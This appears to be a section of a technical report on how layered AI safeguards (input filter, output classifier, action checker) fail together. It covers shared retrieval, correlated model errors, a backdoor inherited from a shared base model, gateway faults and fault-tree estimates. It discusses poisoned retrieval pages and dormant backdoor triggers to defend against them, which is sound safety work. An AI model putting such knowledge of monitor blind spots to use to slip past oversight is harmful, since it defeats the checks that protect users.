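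Sharing an index doesn't make a joint failure certain, because a fact-checker may judge the same page differently. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. About 20 said the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The remaining 10 or so presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". An automated fact-checker that finds conflicting reports has to approve or reject the claim, and it fails open if it approves.

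The company could stop the fact-checker from using any page that the assistant cited. That would help against a single planted page like Germain's, but less against a network that publishes the same story on dozens of sites. The action checker could compare the auditor's email address, from the start of this section, with the signed contract or a supplier database that few people can edit.

### Comparing sources and errors

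The company can test for shared retrieval by asking each system the same questions.

1. Prepare three groups of questions: common ones with plenty of good coverage, specialised ones from the company's own work, and ones about false claims that are already circulating. The company should know the right answers before it starts.
2. Put each question to every system on the same day, from the same place, in a new session. Ask it at least four times. Alyukov and colleagues found that whether Gemini supported a false claim differed in 17% of comparisons between repeated answers, against 3% to 4% for the other three assistants. Location mattered too, since the assistants cited Russian state-controlled sources less often from Manchester than from Bern.
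3. Save the search queries, the retrieved passages and the answer. If a supplier provides only citations, record that limit, because a citation list may leave out pages that influenced the answer.
4. For each pair of systems, divide the number of pages that both returned by the number of different pages they returned in total. If one returned ten pages, the other eight, and four were the same, the overlap is 4 ÷ 14, or 29%. Then repeat the calculation for whole websites, and check whether different pages copied the same original.
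5. In a separate column, record whether both answers were right, only one was wrong, both were wrong in different ways, or both made the same error.
6. Repeat any question that produced a shared error with web search turned off. If both systems still make the error, it probably comes from their training.

| Sources | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same false page | Same error | The page caused both failures |
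| Same false page | One system is wrong | They share retrieval, but the models treat the page differently |
| No page in common | Same error | Copies of one story, or a fault from training |
| No page in common | One system is wrong | No sign of a shared fault on this question |

Low overlap across all questions is not enough reason to treat the systems as separate. MentionsAPI (2026) repeats a figure from another firm's analysis that only 11% of the websites cited by ChatGPT or Perplexity were cited by both. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over many subjects. If only two pages exist on a specialised question, both systems may return the same two pages.

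The company can test for a shared index more directly by publishing a harmless page on its own website that defines an invented word, then checking which systems can explain the word and how soon after publication. It should then delete the page and time how long the word remains in the systems' answers. The same method works inside the company with a test document in the retrieval corpus, where the company can read the assistant's and the action checker's search results directly.

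The company should date each result, because suppliers can change their search methods without announcing it. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, describes a change in August 2026 that became known because an outside firm was tracking ChatGPT's searches. The company should also rerun a short version of the test every month and whenever a supplier releases a new model.

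## Measuring whether systems fail together

If the company finds that two safeguards share a component, it knows they could fail together, but not how often they do. To estimate that, it has to give both safeguards the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail. This count shows how much the second safeguard adds to the first.

### Running the test

1. The company samples test cases from its own traffic and adds harmful ones relevant to the top event. The input filter reads a user's message and the output classifier reads the assistant's reply, so each test case has to be a complete exchange, including any proposed action.
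2. Every safeguard judges its part of every exchange, in the format it receives in service.
3. The company records each result separately, because averages hide what it needs to know. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges might miss the same ones or entirely different ones. Crashes and timeouts belong in the record too, in a column of their own.
4. People decide the correct verdicts, at least for a large sample. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A grader descended from base model A could therefore hide the joint failures of the filter and the classifier.
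5. The company repeats the test with a new random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports dependence among a model's answers in every run that shared a seed or a prompt, and none in runs with independent draws.
6. Before looking at the results, the company writes down its null model, the assumption about how often independent systems would fail together.

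### Three measures from one table

Suppose the filter and the classifier each give every exchange one of four labels: harmless, fraud, violence or private data. They judge 1,000 exchanges, and each gets 100 wrong.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Filter wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The joint-failure ratio divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence:

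0.04 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 4.

The two safeguards fail together four times as often as independent ones would. This ratio would be 1 if they failed independently, and below 1 if they tended to fail on different exchanges.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, with a one for each failure. If p and q are the two failure rates, then

phi = (joint rate − pq) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)) = (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.33.

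Agreement when both are wrong is the share of joint failures on which the two systems gave the same wrong answer. If the filter and the classifier chose the same wrong label on 30 of the 40 exchanges they both got wrong, their agreement is 75%. If each had picked at random among the three wrong labels, their expected agreement would be 33%.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same pair. In the example at the start of this report, two safeguards each missed 1 exchange in 100, and a tenth of their failures had a common cause. Their joint-failure ratio is about 11, but phi is only 0.10. When two safeguards have the same low failure rate and share a cause of this kind, phi is close to the beta factor. The ratio is the better guide to how wrong the simple multiplication was, but it can't be compared across pairs with different failure rates, because two safeguards that each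 fail 10% of the time can't have a ratio above 10.

Phi has an upper limit too. If the filter fails on 10% of exchanges and the classifier on 2%, phi can't exceed 0.43, even if the filter misses everything the classifier misses. An assessor could therefore mistake complete overlap for a moderate correlation.

Agreement when both systems are wrong is most useful as a clue to a common cause. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and it is useless for filters that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", since two such filters always agree when both are wrong. For the fault tree, the company should count only the harmful exchanges that both safeguards labelled harmless, because any other pair of wrong labels would still have blocked the exchange.

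All three figures need a margin of error. With 40 joint failures, chance could plausibly have produced a count between about 29 and 54, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.4.

### What comparisons of many models found

Kim and colleagues compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. One, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covered 71 models and included the matching answers of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3.

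| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Change if one company made both | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both had the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Change if both were more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The expected rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten options. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. "More accurate than average" means that each model's accuracy is one standard deviation above the mean.

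On Helm, then, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer in whether models made the same errors. If a company replaced its classifier with a more accurate one from a different supplier, the new classifier might miss fewer cases, but the company's other safeguards might also miss a larger share of the cases it did miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from the share of questions on which two models agree, subtract the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, and divide by the largest value that difference could take. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. For the filter and the classifier above, the observed agreement is 0.87 (840 shared correct labels and 30 matching errors), and the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3 =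 0.813. The score is (0.87 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.30. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models, scores for pairs of models from different developers rose with accuracy.

Both studies compare the observed agreement with a simple estimate of the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues assume in their baseline that all wrong answers are equally likely, although a good model may choose a nearly right answer more often. They acknowledge this limit, and also that some questions are harder than others.

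The same problem affects their test on job applications. They simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). But some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case 20 careful human recruiters working separately would have rejected them too.

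### How question difficulty changes the result

The table for the filter and the classifier could have come from two safeguards with no common fault. Suppose 160 of the 1,000 exchanges are hard to judge, and each safeguard gets half of those wrong.

| Exchanges | Number | Filter wrong | Classifier wrong | Both wrong, if independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 160 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
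| Easy | 840 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 40.5 |

The observed count was 40, four times the number expected under the simpler null model. It would be no higher than expected under a null model that allows for difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this change to the null model for the Helm and Hugging Face questions. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

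Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these values from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and correlated what was left. When they treated all items as equally difficult, most pairs of models had clearly correlated errors. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially and some became slightly negative.

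That could mean that the models fail together only because some questions are hard. It could also mean that the models share a real weakness, which the method has counted as question difficulty. The method estimates difficulty from the same models it is testing, so questions that expose a weakness common to all of them look hard.

A second experiment showed that this can happen. Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and could be expected to make similar mistakes. The correlation nearly vanished when the researchers analysed the forests alone, but appeared when they added other types of model that got different people right and wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's models in the Helm data looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other developers.

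Jo and colleagues also proved that any pattern of joint failures, however strong, fits some null model with enough hidden factors. An analyst therefore can't settle the matter by choosing the best-fitting null model, and has to decide beforehand what the null model should be allowed to explain. Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models in Helm have a common weakness. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which followed developers and model families more than subject or overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real common structure.

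Difficulty can also be measured without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it by how much people disagreed on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. Nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average phi between models was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models' errors, and the average fell to 0.06. By this measure, difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation.

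These results are compatible. Jo and colleagues count a question as difficult if people find it easy but every model gets it wrong, while Kohli does not. They disagree mostly about whether to call such a question "hard" or a common fault. Kohli's measure also has a weakness, because people can agree on an answer that requires knowledge or reasoning that the models lack for unrelated reasons. Kohli's main analysis also used only three levels of difficulty.

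For the company's fault tree, the right measure is the total rate of joint failure on realistic traffic, because 40 harmful exchanges that get past both safeguards do the same damage whether the exchanges were hard to catch or the safeguards shared a fault. Subtracting the effect of difficulty first would make the system look safer than it is.

How hard the 40 exchanges are affects what the company should change. If several models that don't descend from A judge most of them correctly, a new base model for one safeguard should help. If those models fail too, it probably won't, and the company may need a human reviewer or a rule that doesn't depend on a language model. The company couldn't estimate difficulty from its own three safeguards, because two of them descend from A, and exchanges that only A's descendants misjudge would look hard for any model.

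### Other baselines

Running the same test twice provides another baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found no pair of safeguards that measurably failed together more than two repeated runs of the same test did. The repeated runs were themselves strongly correlated, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards were independent. Without this baseline, an assessor could easily blame a pair of safeguards for a correlation that comes from the test.

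Zero can also be the wrong baseline for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two models' errors therefore include the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two people who knew nothing about them picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro's figure may still reflect common mistakes, but comparing it with zero can't show that.

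### The effective number of independent systems

When several systems vote or average their answers, researchers often convert the correlation between them into an effective number of independent systems. If N systems have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N times that of a single system. For independent systems the factor would be 1 ÷ N. The effective number is therefore

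N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r).

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this to copies of one model that bet on the answers to two-option questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies carried as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43. With 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than with one copy.

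| Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 10 forecasters, at the correlation between different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 9 judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore contributed more than using a new prompt with a family already on the panel, but far less than an independent judge would have. The SynthAVE panel still did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of three datasets, and on the main one it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the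 best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that adding judges with positively correlated errors can't increase the independent evidence without limit.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the Tulu 3 models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. They used only 50 questions per trial. The questions came from a set built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies' errors more alike than they would be on other questions.

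Systems can have a low effective number without influencing each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 open models. For any one question, the copies of a model varied independently around their average, but that average was often wrong, and its error was common to every copy. Across questions, the typical correlation between copies was 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent copies. Using 30 copies instead of one reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. When the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, their estimates moved much closer together but the common error remained, so agreement reached this way isn't evidence that the answer is right.

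For an AND gate in the fault tree, the company should enter the measured joint failure rate. It should use the effective number, which describes an average, only for systems that vote. For example, the two safeguards that each miss 1 exchange in 100 and have a phi of 0.10 both fail 11 times in 10,000, because the common cause disables both at once. Their effective number is about 1.8, and raising 0.01 to that power would give a joint rate of only about 2 in 10,000.

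### Predicting joint errors from ordinary text

Testing every possible pair of models takes time, so a cheaper sign of which pairs fail together would be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in the way models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well the answers compressed together. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, the distance between x and y is

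(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y),

where xy is the two texts joined. Suppose that x compresses to 100 units and y to 120. If they have nothing in common, the joined text needs about 220 and the distance is 1. If they have many patterns in common and the joined text needs only 170, the distance is 0.58.

Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters at similar rates. Tieman and Markou estimated this effect by shuffling the bytes in every answer and removed it from the distance. They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and counted matching wrong answers. For their chance baseline, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers. This deals with the objection to Kim and colleagues' baseline.

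More distant pairs made fewer matching errors. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and matching errors averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Matching errors fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

The relationship is weak, and even the most distant pairs made more matching errors than chance would predict. The correction matters a great deal, since without it the relationship was mildly reversed. Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as pairwise and observational, and they didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable. The company could use the distance to decide which candidate classifiers to test first, but it would still have to count joint failures.

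### How many trials a rare joint failure needs

Good safeguards rarely fail together, so a modest test may find no joint failures at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. To bring the bound down to 4 in 10,000, the company needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 7,490,

or about 7,500 harmful exchanges with no joint failure. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. A bound of 1 in 10,000, the rate that multiplication gave for the two safeguards at the start of this report, would take about 30,000. If one joint failure turns up along the way, the bound of 4 in 10,000 requires about 11,900 trials instead of 7,500.

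A smaller test can easily miss a serious common cause. In a test of 1,000 exchanges, the two safeguards with a joint failure rate of 11 in 10,000 would show no joint failures about a third of the time. An assessor who then reported a correlation of zero would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of eleven.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Suppose the company writes 75 harmful exchanges and has a model reword each one 100 times. If the results for rewordings of the same exchange have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number gives 7,500 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), so the whole set provides about as much information as 150 separate exchanges. The bound also applies only to the mix of exchanges in the test, not to texts that an attacker chooses.

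The company can make better use of its data by estimating the second factor directly, which is the classifier's miss rate on harmful exchanges that the filter missed. Each time someone finds such an exchange, the company can run it through the classifier. If the classifier catches all of 300 such exchanges, the upper bound on that miss rate is about 1%. The exchanges have to be found without relying on the classifier, for example by having people read a random sample of traffic in full. If the company knows about them only because the classifier flagged them, the classifier will have a perfect record whatever its true miss rate.

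### Faults that ordinary tests leave dormant

More trials do little to reveal a dormant fault. If the filter and the classifier have inherited a backdoor from A, and 1 message in a million contains its trigger, a test with 7,500 messages has less than a 1% chance of including the trigger. Without the trigger, the measured correlation would be the same as if the backdoor did not exist.

Accidental faults can also stay dormant during a test. For example, a safeguard may crash on a character that no test message contains, or fail when a key expires after the test. Even if such a failure happened during the test, a count of verdicts would not include it, because a safeguard that has stopped gives no verdict. Testers also tend to restart crashed runs and discard the incomplete results, so the procedure keeps crashes and timeouts in the record.

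A high joint-failure rate is therefore a good reason to look for a common cause, but a low rate doesn't justify changing a "yes" in the inventory to "no". The company can make the test more likely to reveal shared faults by adding cases aimed at each shared component, such as very long messages for the engine, rare characters for the tokenizer, known triggers for the base model and a stopped database for the gateway. It should report these results separately, because mixing them with ordinary traffic would distort the average rate. The company can't add a case for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, so the fault tree needs a separate event for the shared base model, with a probability that doesn't come from the test.

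## Putting shared components into the fault tree

The company now has a list of shared components and joint failure rates for some pairs of safeguards. Its fault tree still shows three separate safeguards under an AND gate, as if they failed independently. An analyst can add each shared cause as its own event or use one parameter to represent them all, and most trees need some of both.

### A separate event or a parameter

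In explicit modelling, each shared cause becomes an event in the tree, such as "the gateway skips the checks". Rausand and Lundteigen name human errors, power or cooling failures, shared equipment and environmental events as typical candidates. In implicit modelling, one event covers all the shared causes that nobody has named, and a parameter sets its probability. Rausand and Lundteigen advise explicit modelling where data support the event, and implicit modelling for the rest. In *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) adds that parameters are useful for causes that analysts can't observe in any one component, such as weaknesses in design or operating practice.

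*Quantitative Aspects of Common Cause Failures and Review of Commonly Applied Models* calls explicit modelling cumbersome and finds a single parameter most effective for typical air traffic systems. But a parameter doesn't show what to change. If the tree records only that 10% of failures have a shared cause, moving a safeguard to another gateway doesn't change the calculated risk until the analyst picks a new percentage, and the tree provides no basis for choosing one.

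The gateway, the engine and base model A are all in the company's inventory, so each should be an explicit event in the fault tree. Similarly, when several systems in a nuclear plant depend on one digital control system, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends modelling that dependence explicitly rather than with the parameters used for hardware.

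### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the most common parameter, the beta factor, in 1975. If three similar safeguards each miss a harmful request with probability Q, and a fraction β of each one's misses come from shared causes, then

P(all three miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³,

where βQ is the shared part and (1 − β)Q is each safeguard's own misses.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every component in the group, and that all the components have the same failure rate. When the rates differ, analysts often use their geometric mean, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only for rates of similar size. If a filter has a miss rate of 0.05 for harmful requests and a classifier has a miss rate of 0.0002, the geometric mean is about 0.0032, and a beta of 0.1 gives a shared failure rate of 0.00032. That is impossible, because the two can't fail together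 more often than the classifier fails at all.

### When a shared cause defeats only some of the safeguards

A fault in A can reach the input filter and the output classifier but not the action checker. The beta-factor model has no place for such a cause. The alpha-factor model does, because it counts failure events by how many components each one affected. In a group of m components, if n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of them failed,

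α_k = n_k ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

Suppose an operator has records of 100 failure events for three similar safeguards. One safeguard failed in 90 of them, two in 8, and all three in 2, so the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. These events contain 90 + 16 + 6 = 112 individual failures, or about 37 for each safeguard, and 2 of those 37 (5.4%) were part of a triple failure. If each safeguard misses 2% of harmful requests, a shared cause defeats all three on about 0.054 × 2% = 0.11% of them. The beta-factor model would treat all 22 individual failures in the double and triple events as part of triple failures. Beta would then be 22 ÷ 112, or 0.20, giving an estimate of 0.4%, nearly four times as high.

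The alpha-factor model still treats every pair of safeguards as equally likely to fail together, which is wrong for the company because only one of its three pairs shares a base model. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, also describes the model as relying on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. The model therefore needs a lot of records, and would be better suited to a hosting firm that runs the same three filters for hundreds of customers than to a company with one assistant.

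The binomial failure rate model, also from Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture, is a better fit for a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened. It separates the frequency of shocks from the probability p that each component fails in a shock. If p is 0.2 for each of three components, all three fail in 0.8% of shocks and at least two fail in 10.4%. The shock rate is hard to estimate in a plant because nobody records shocks that cause no failures. A tester who knows the backdoor's trigger can supply the shocks and count every result. However, the model also assumes that components respond to a shock independently of each other.

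### Where the customary 0.1 comes from

A beta of 0.1 is mostly a default for analysts without data. NASA's risk assessment guide suggests this default, according to *Typical Common Cause?*, a blog post on industrial safety. Jones, also at NASA, gives 0.1 as a typical value. Other values come from checklists, in which an analyst scores a design on factors such as separation, similarity and procedures, then converts the total into a beta.

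| Beta | Components | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.05 | Computers that decide when to shut equipment down | IEC 61508 checklist of 37 questions |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | Sensors, and valves or switches that carry out the shutdown | The same checklist |
| 0.001 to 0.30 | Redundant equipment in general | Humphreys' checklist (1987) |
| 0.10 | Spacecraft systems without better data | NASA guide, as reported by the blog post |
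| 0.13 | Space Shuttle | NASA study, as reported by the blog post |

None of these figures carries over to models and software. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause, and many failures of physical components come from parts wearing out one at a time, which weights and code don't do. Two copies of one filter, running with the same settings, miss the same messages, so their beta is close to 1. Humphreys' checklist can't give a value above about 0.3, even if the analyst gives every item the worst score. Two filters with little in common might have a beta well below 0.1, but an analyst can't get that value from a table for pumps.

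Beta varies for hardware too. Ma and colleagues put the chance that a pump's failure to start involves both pumps in a pair at 0.0107, rising to 0.0347 for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or heat. Their starting estimates for strainers are two to three times the general ones. Causes may also differ between industries. Govardhan Rao's railway data point mainly to operational factors, whereas IEC 61508 concentrates on design defences. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 look arbitrary and are unexplained. Govardhan Rao says the scores reflect the technology of their time and often make beta too high, but this is based on experience with conventional equipment.

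An analyst who has nothing better can still use a guessed beta for the unnamed causes, provided that the report shows results for several values. With three safeguards that each miss 0.02 of harmful requests, the joint miss rate is roughly beta multiplied by 0.02, so it is about 0.0002 for a beta of 0.01, 0.002 for a beta of 0.1, and 0.01 for a beta of 0.5.

### The example system, step by step

The inputs below are invented to show the method, and none is an estimate for a real product.

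- The input filter, the output classifier and the action checker each miss 0.02 of harmful requests for reasons of their own.
- A fault inherited from A makes the filter and the classifier both miss another 0.001 of harmful requests.
- A gateway fault disables all three safeguards for 0.0005 of the time, or about 4.4 hours a year (0.0005 × 8,760). During those hours the gateway still passes requests to the assistant.

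If harmful requests arrive evenly through the year, 0.0005 of them fall in those hours.

**Independence.** An analyst who ignores the shared causes gets 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

With a beta of 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The remaining misses coincide on 0.018 × 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.0000058 of requests. The total is about 0.002, or 250 times the figure for independent misses.

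**Explicit causes.** A harmful request can get past all three safeguards by three routes:

1. The gateway fault is enough by itself: 0.0005.
2. The fault from A defeats the filter and the classifier, and the action checker misses the request for its own reasons: 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002.
3. All three miss it for their own reasons: 0.000008.

These add up to 0.000528, or about 0.00053, which is 66 times the independent figure. (Simple addition counts a request twice if two routes are open at once, but correcting for this doesn't change the first three digits.)

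The company could take the action checker off the gateway, so that the email and database tools call it directly. A gateway fault would then let a request through only if the action checker also missed it, which happens on 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001 of requests. Alternatively, the company could move the output classifier to another base model. The fault from A would then defeat only the filter, and a request would get through only if both other safeguards missed it, which happens on 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0000004 of requests.

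| Route | As built | Action checker off the gateway | Classifier on another base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway fault | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Fault from A | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0000004 |
| Three separate misses | 0.000008 | 0.000008 | 0.000008 |
| Total | 0.00053 | 0.000038 | 0.00051 |

Taking the action checker off the gateway cuts the total by a factor of 14, while changing the base model cuts it by about 4%. With both changes, the total is about 0.000018.

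These failures would be clustered in time, which an average doesn't show. If the company receives 10,000 harmful requests a year, it should expect about five to get past all three safeguards as built. Nearly all of those would get through during the 4.4 hours of gateway faults, and the system would look almost perfect for the rest of the year.

An analyst can easily draw the right tree and still calculate the wrong probability. Suppose the analyst enters the gateway fault and the fault from A under each safeguard they affect, adds up each branch, and then multiplies the branches at the AND gate. The filter and the classifier each fail on 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0215 of requests and the action checker on 0.0205, so the product is about 0.0000095. This is 56 times too low, because the multiplication treats one gateway fault as three unrelated faults that coincide. Fault-tree software avoids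 this error if the event has the same name in every branch, but not if the analyst has entered it as "gateway fault 1", "gateway fault 2" and "gateway fault 3".

The calculation also omits the inference engine that the three safeguards share, which needs its own event. More seriously, route 3 assumes that the safeguards' own misses are independent, which the measured correlations between models make doubtful. If a tenth of those misses came from unnamed causes that defeat all three safeguards, the total would rise from 0.00053 to about 0.0025. Taking the action checker off the gateway would then reduce the total only to about 0.0020. If the company has measured how often all three safeguards miss the same request while everything is running, that figure should replace the 0.000008 in route 3.

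### Choosing the inputs

Incident records are the best source of data on faults that stop or bypass a safeguard. Suppose the gateway skipped the checks twice in three years, for a total of 13.2 hours. Dividing that by the 26,280 hours in three years gives the 0.0005 used above. The total should include only the hours when the gateway failed open, so the records have to show what happened to requests during each fault.

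How long such a fault lasts depends on how soon someone notices it. Regular checks find a hidden fault, on average, half an interval after it begins. If the company sends a test message every 12 hours, the fault lasts about 6 hours before detection, plus perhaps 0.6 hours for the repair. An hourly test would cut the average duration from 6.6 hours to 1.1 hours and reduce the gateway's contribution to a sixth of its previous value. The total would fall to about 0.00011 without any change to the design.

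Records of joint failures are scarce even in industries that collect them carefully. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, 2 of them complete failures. They warn that this decline will make estimates harder to produce. A company with three safeguards will have even fewer records, so it should also record joint failures that a human reviewer caught.

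Experiments can provide data that the records lack. For the fault from A, the company could run 10,000 varied harmful requests and count those that both of A's descendants miss but several unrelated models of similar quality catch. If there were 10, the estimate would be 0.001. This estimate is rough because A's descendants could miss some of these requests for separate reasons. For the gateway, the company could stop it in a test system to measure how likely a harmful request is to get through once the gateway has failed. The test can't show how often the gateway fails in service, so the analyst has to take that frequency from the records and multiply it by the probability from the test.

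The company has to rely on expert judgement for inputs that nobody has measured, such as the share of ordinary misses with an unnamed common cause. Each expert should give a low, a middle and a high value, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. Answering 0.1 because it is customary adds no information. The report should mark the input as a judgement and show where the experts disagree, because an average of 0.01 and 0.5 describes neither view.

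### Reporting a range

Two gateway faults in three years are weak evidence about the long-run rate. If such faults occur at random, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it. The 10 shared misses in the experiment are compatible with rates from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The table shows the total when one input at a time is set to its low or high value. The ranges in the last two rows are invented judgements.

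| Input | Low and high values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with a gateway fault | 0.00006 to 0.0018 | 0.00009 to 0.0018 |
| Requests affected by the fault from A | 0.0005 to 0.0018 | 0.00052 to 0.00054 |
| Each safeguard's own miss rate | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.00052 to 0.00054 |
| Share of those misses with an unnamed common cause | 0 to 0.1 | 0.00053 to 0.0025 |

More testing of the fault from A would barely narrow the range of the result. The company would learn more by studying its gateway logs and running all three safeguards on the same requests.

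To vary all the inputs at once, the analyst can draw a value for each from its range, calculate the total, repeat this several thousand times, and report the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. Inputs that rest on the same evidence should rise and fall together. For example, if one set of test requests produced all three miss rates and was too easy, all three rates are too low. Setting every input to its worst value gives an upper limit for this tree, not a 95% bound. The procedure does not account for a shared component that is missing from the tree.

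### Counting each cause once

A cause can be counted twice, once within a measured failure rate and again as a separate event. In the example, each safeguard's miss rate of 0.02 excludes the fault from A. If the company had measured 0.02 on ordinary traffic, the figure would already include that fault's 0.001, and the filter's and the classifier's own miss rates would be about 0.019. The total would barely change in this case, from 0.000528 to 0.000527, because most of it comes from the gateway.

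The error can be large with a beta factor. Suppose the company's records contain 10 joint failures, 8 of them caused by the gateway. An analyst who estimates beta from all 10 and then adds an event for the gateway counts those 8 twice. The analyst should remove them and estimate beta from the remaining 2. The same care applies to a measured joint miss rate, which already includes any requests that the fault from A affected during the test.

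Incident records can also list the same failure more than once. One gateway fault may appear as three incidents because each safeguard's team filed its own report. A bad software release may be listed under "malicious release" in one place and "gateway fault" in another. If the gateway's 13.2 hours include the time lost to that release, a separate event for the release would count that time again. It helps to list beside each event the incidents used to estimate its probability, and to check that no incident appears twice.

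### Malicious faults

Malicious faults have no stable frequency. The two malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 happened in different ways, so "two a year" would be a poor forecast. An attacker may also choose a target because its operator relies on one shared component.

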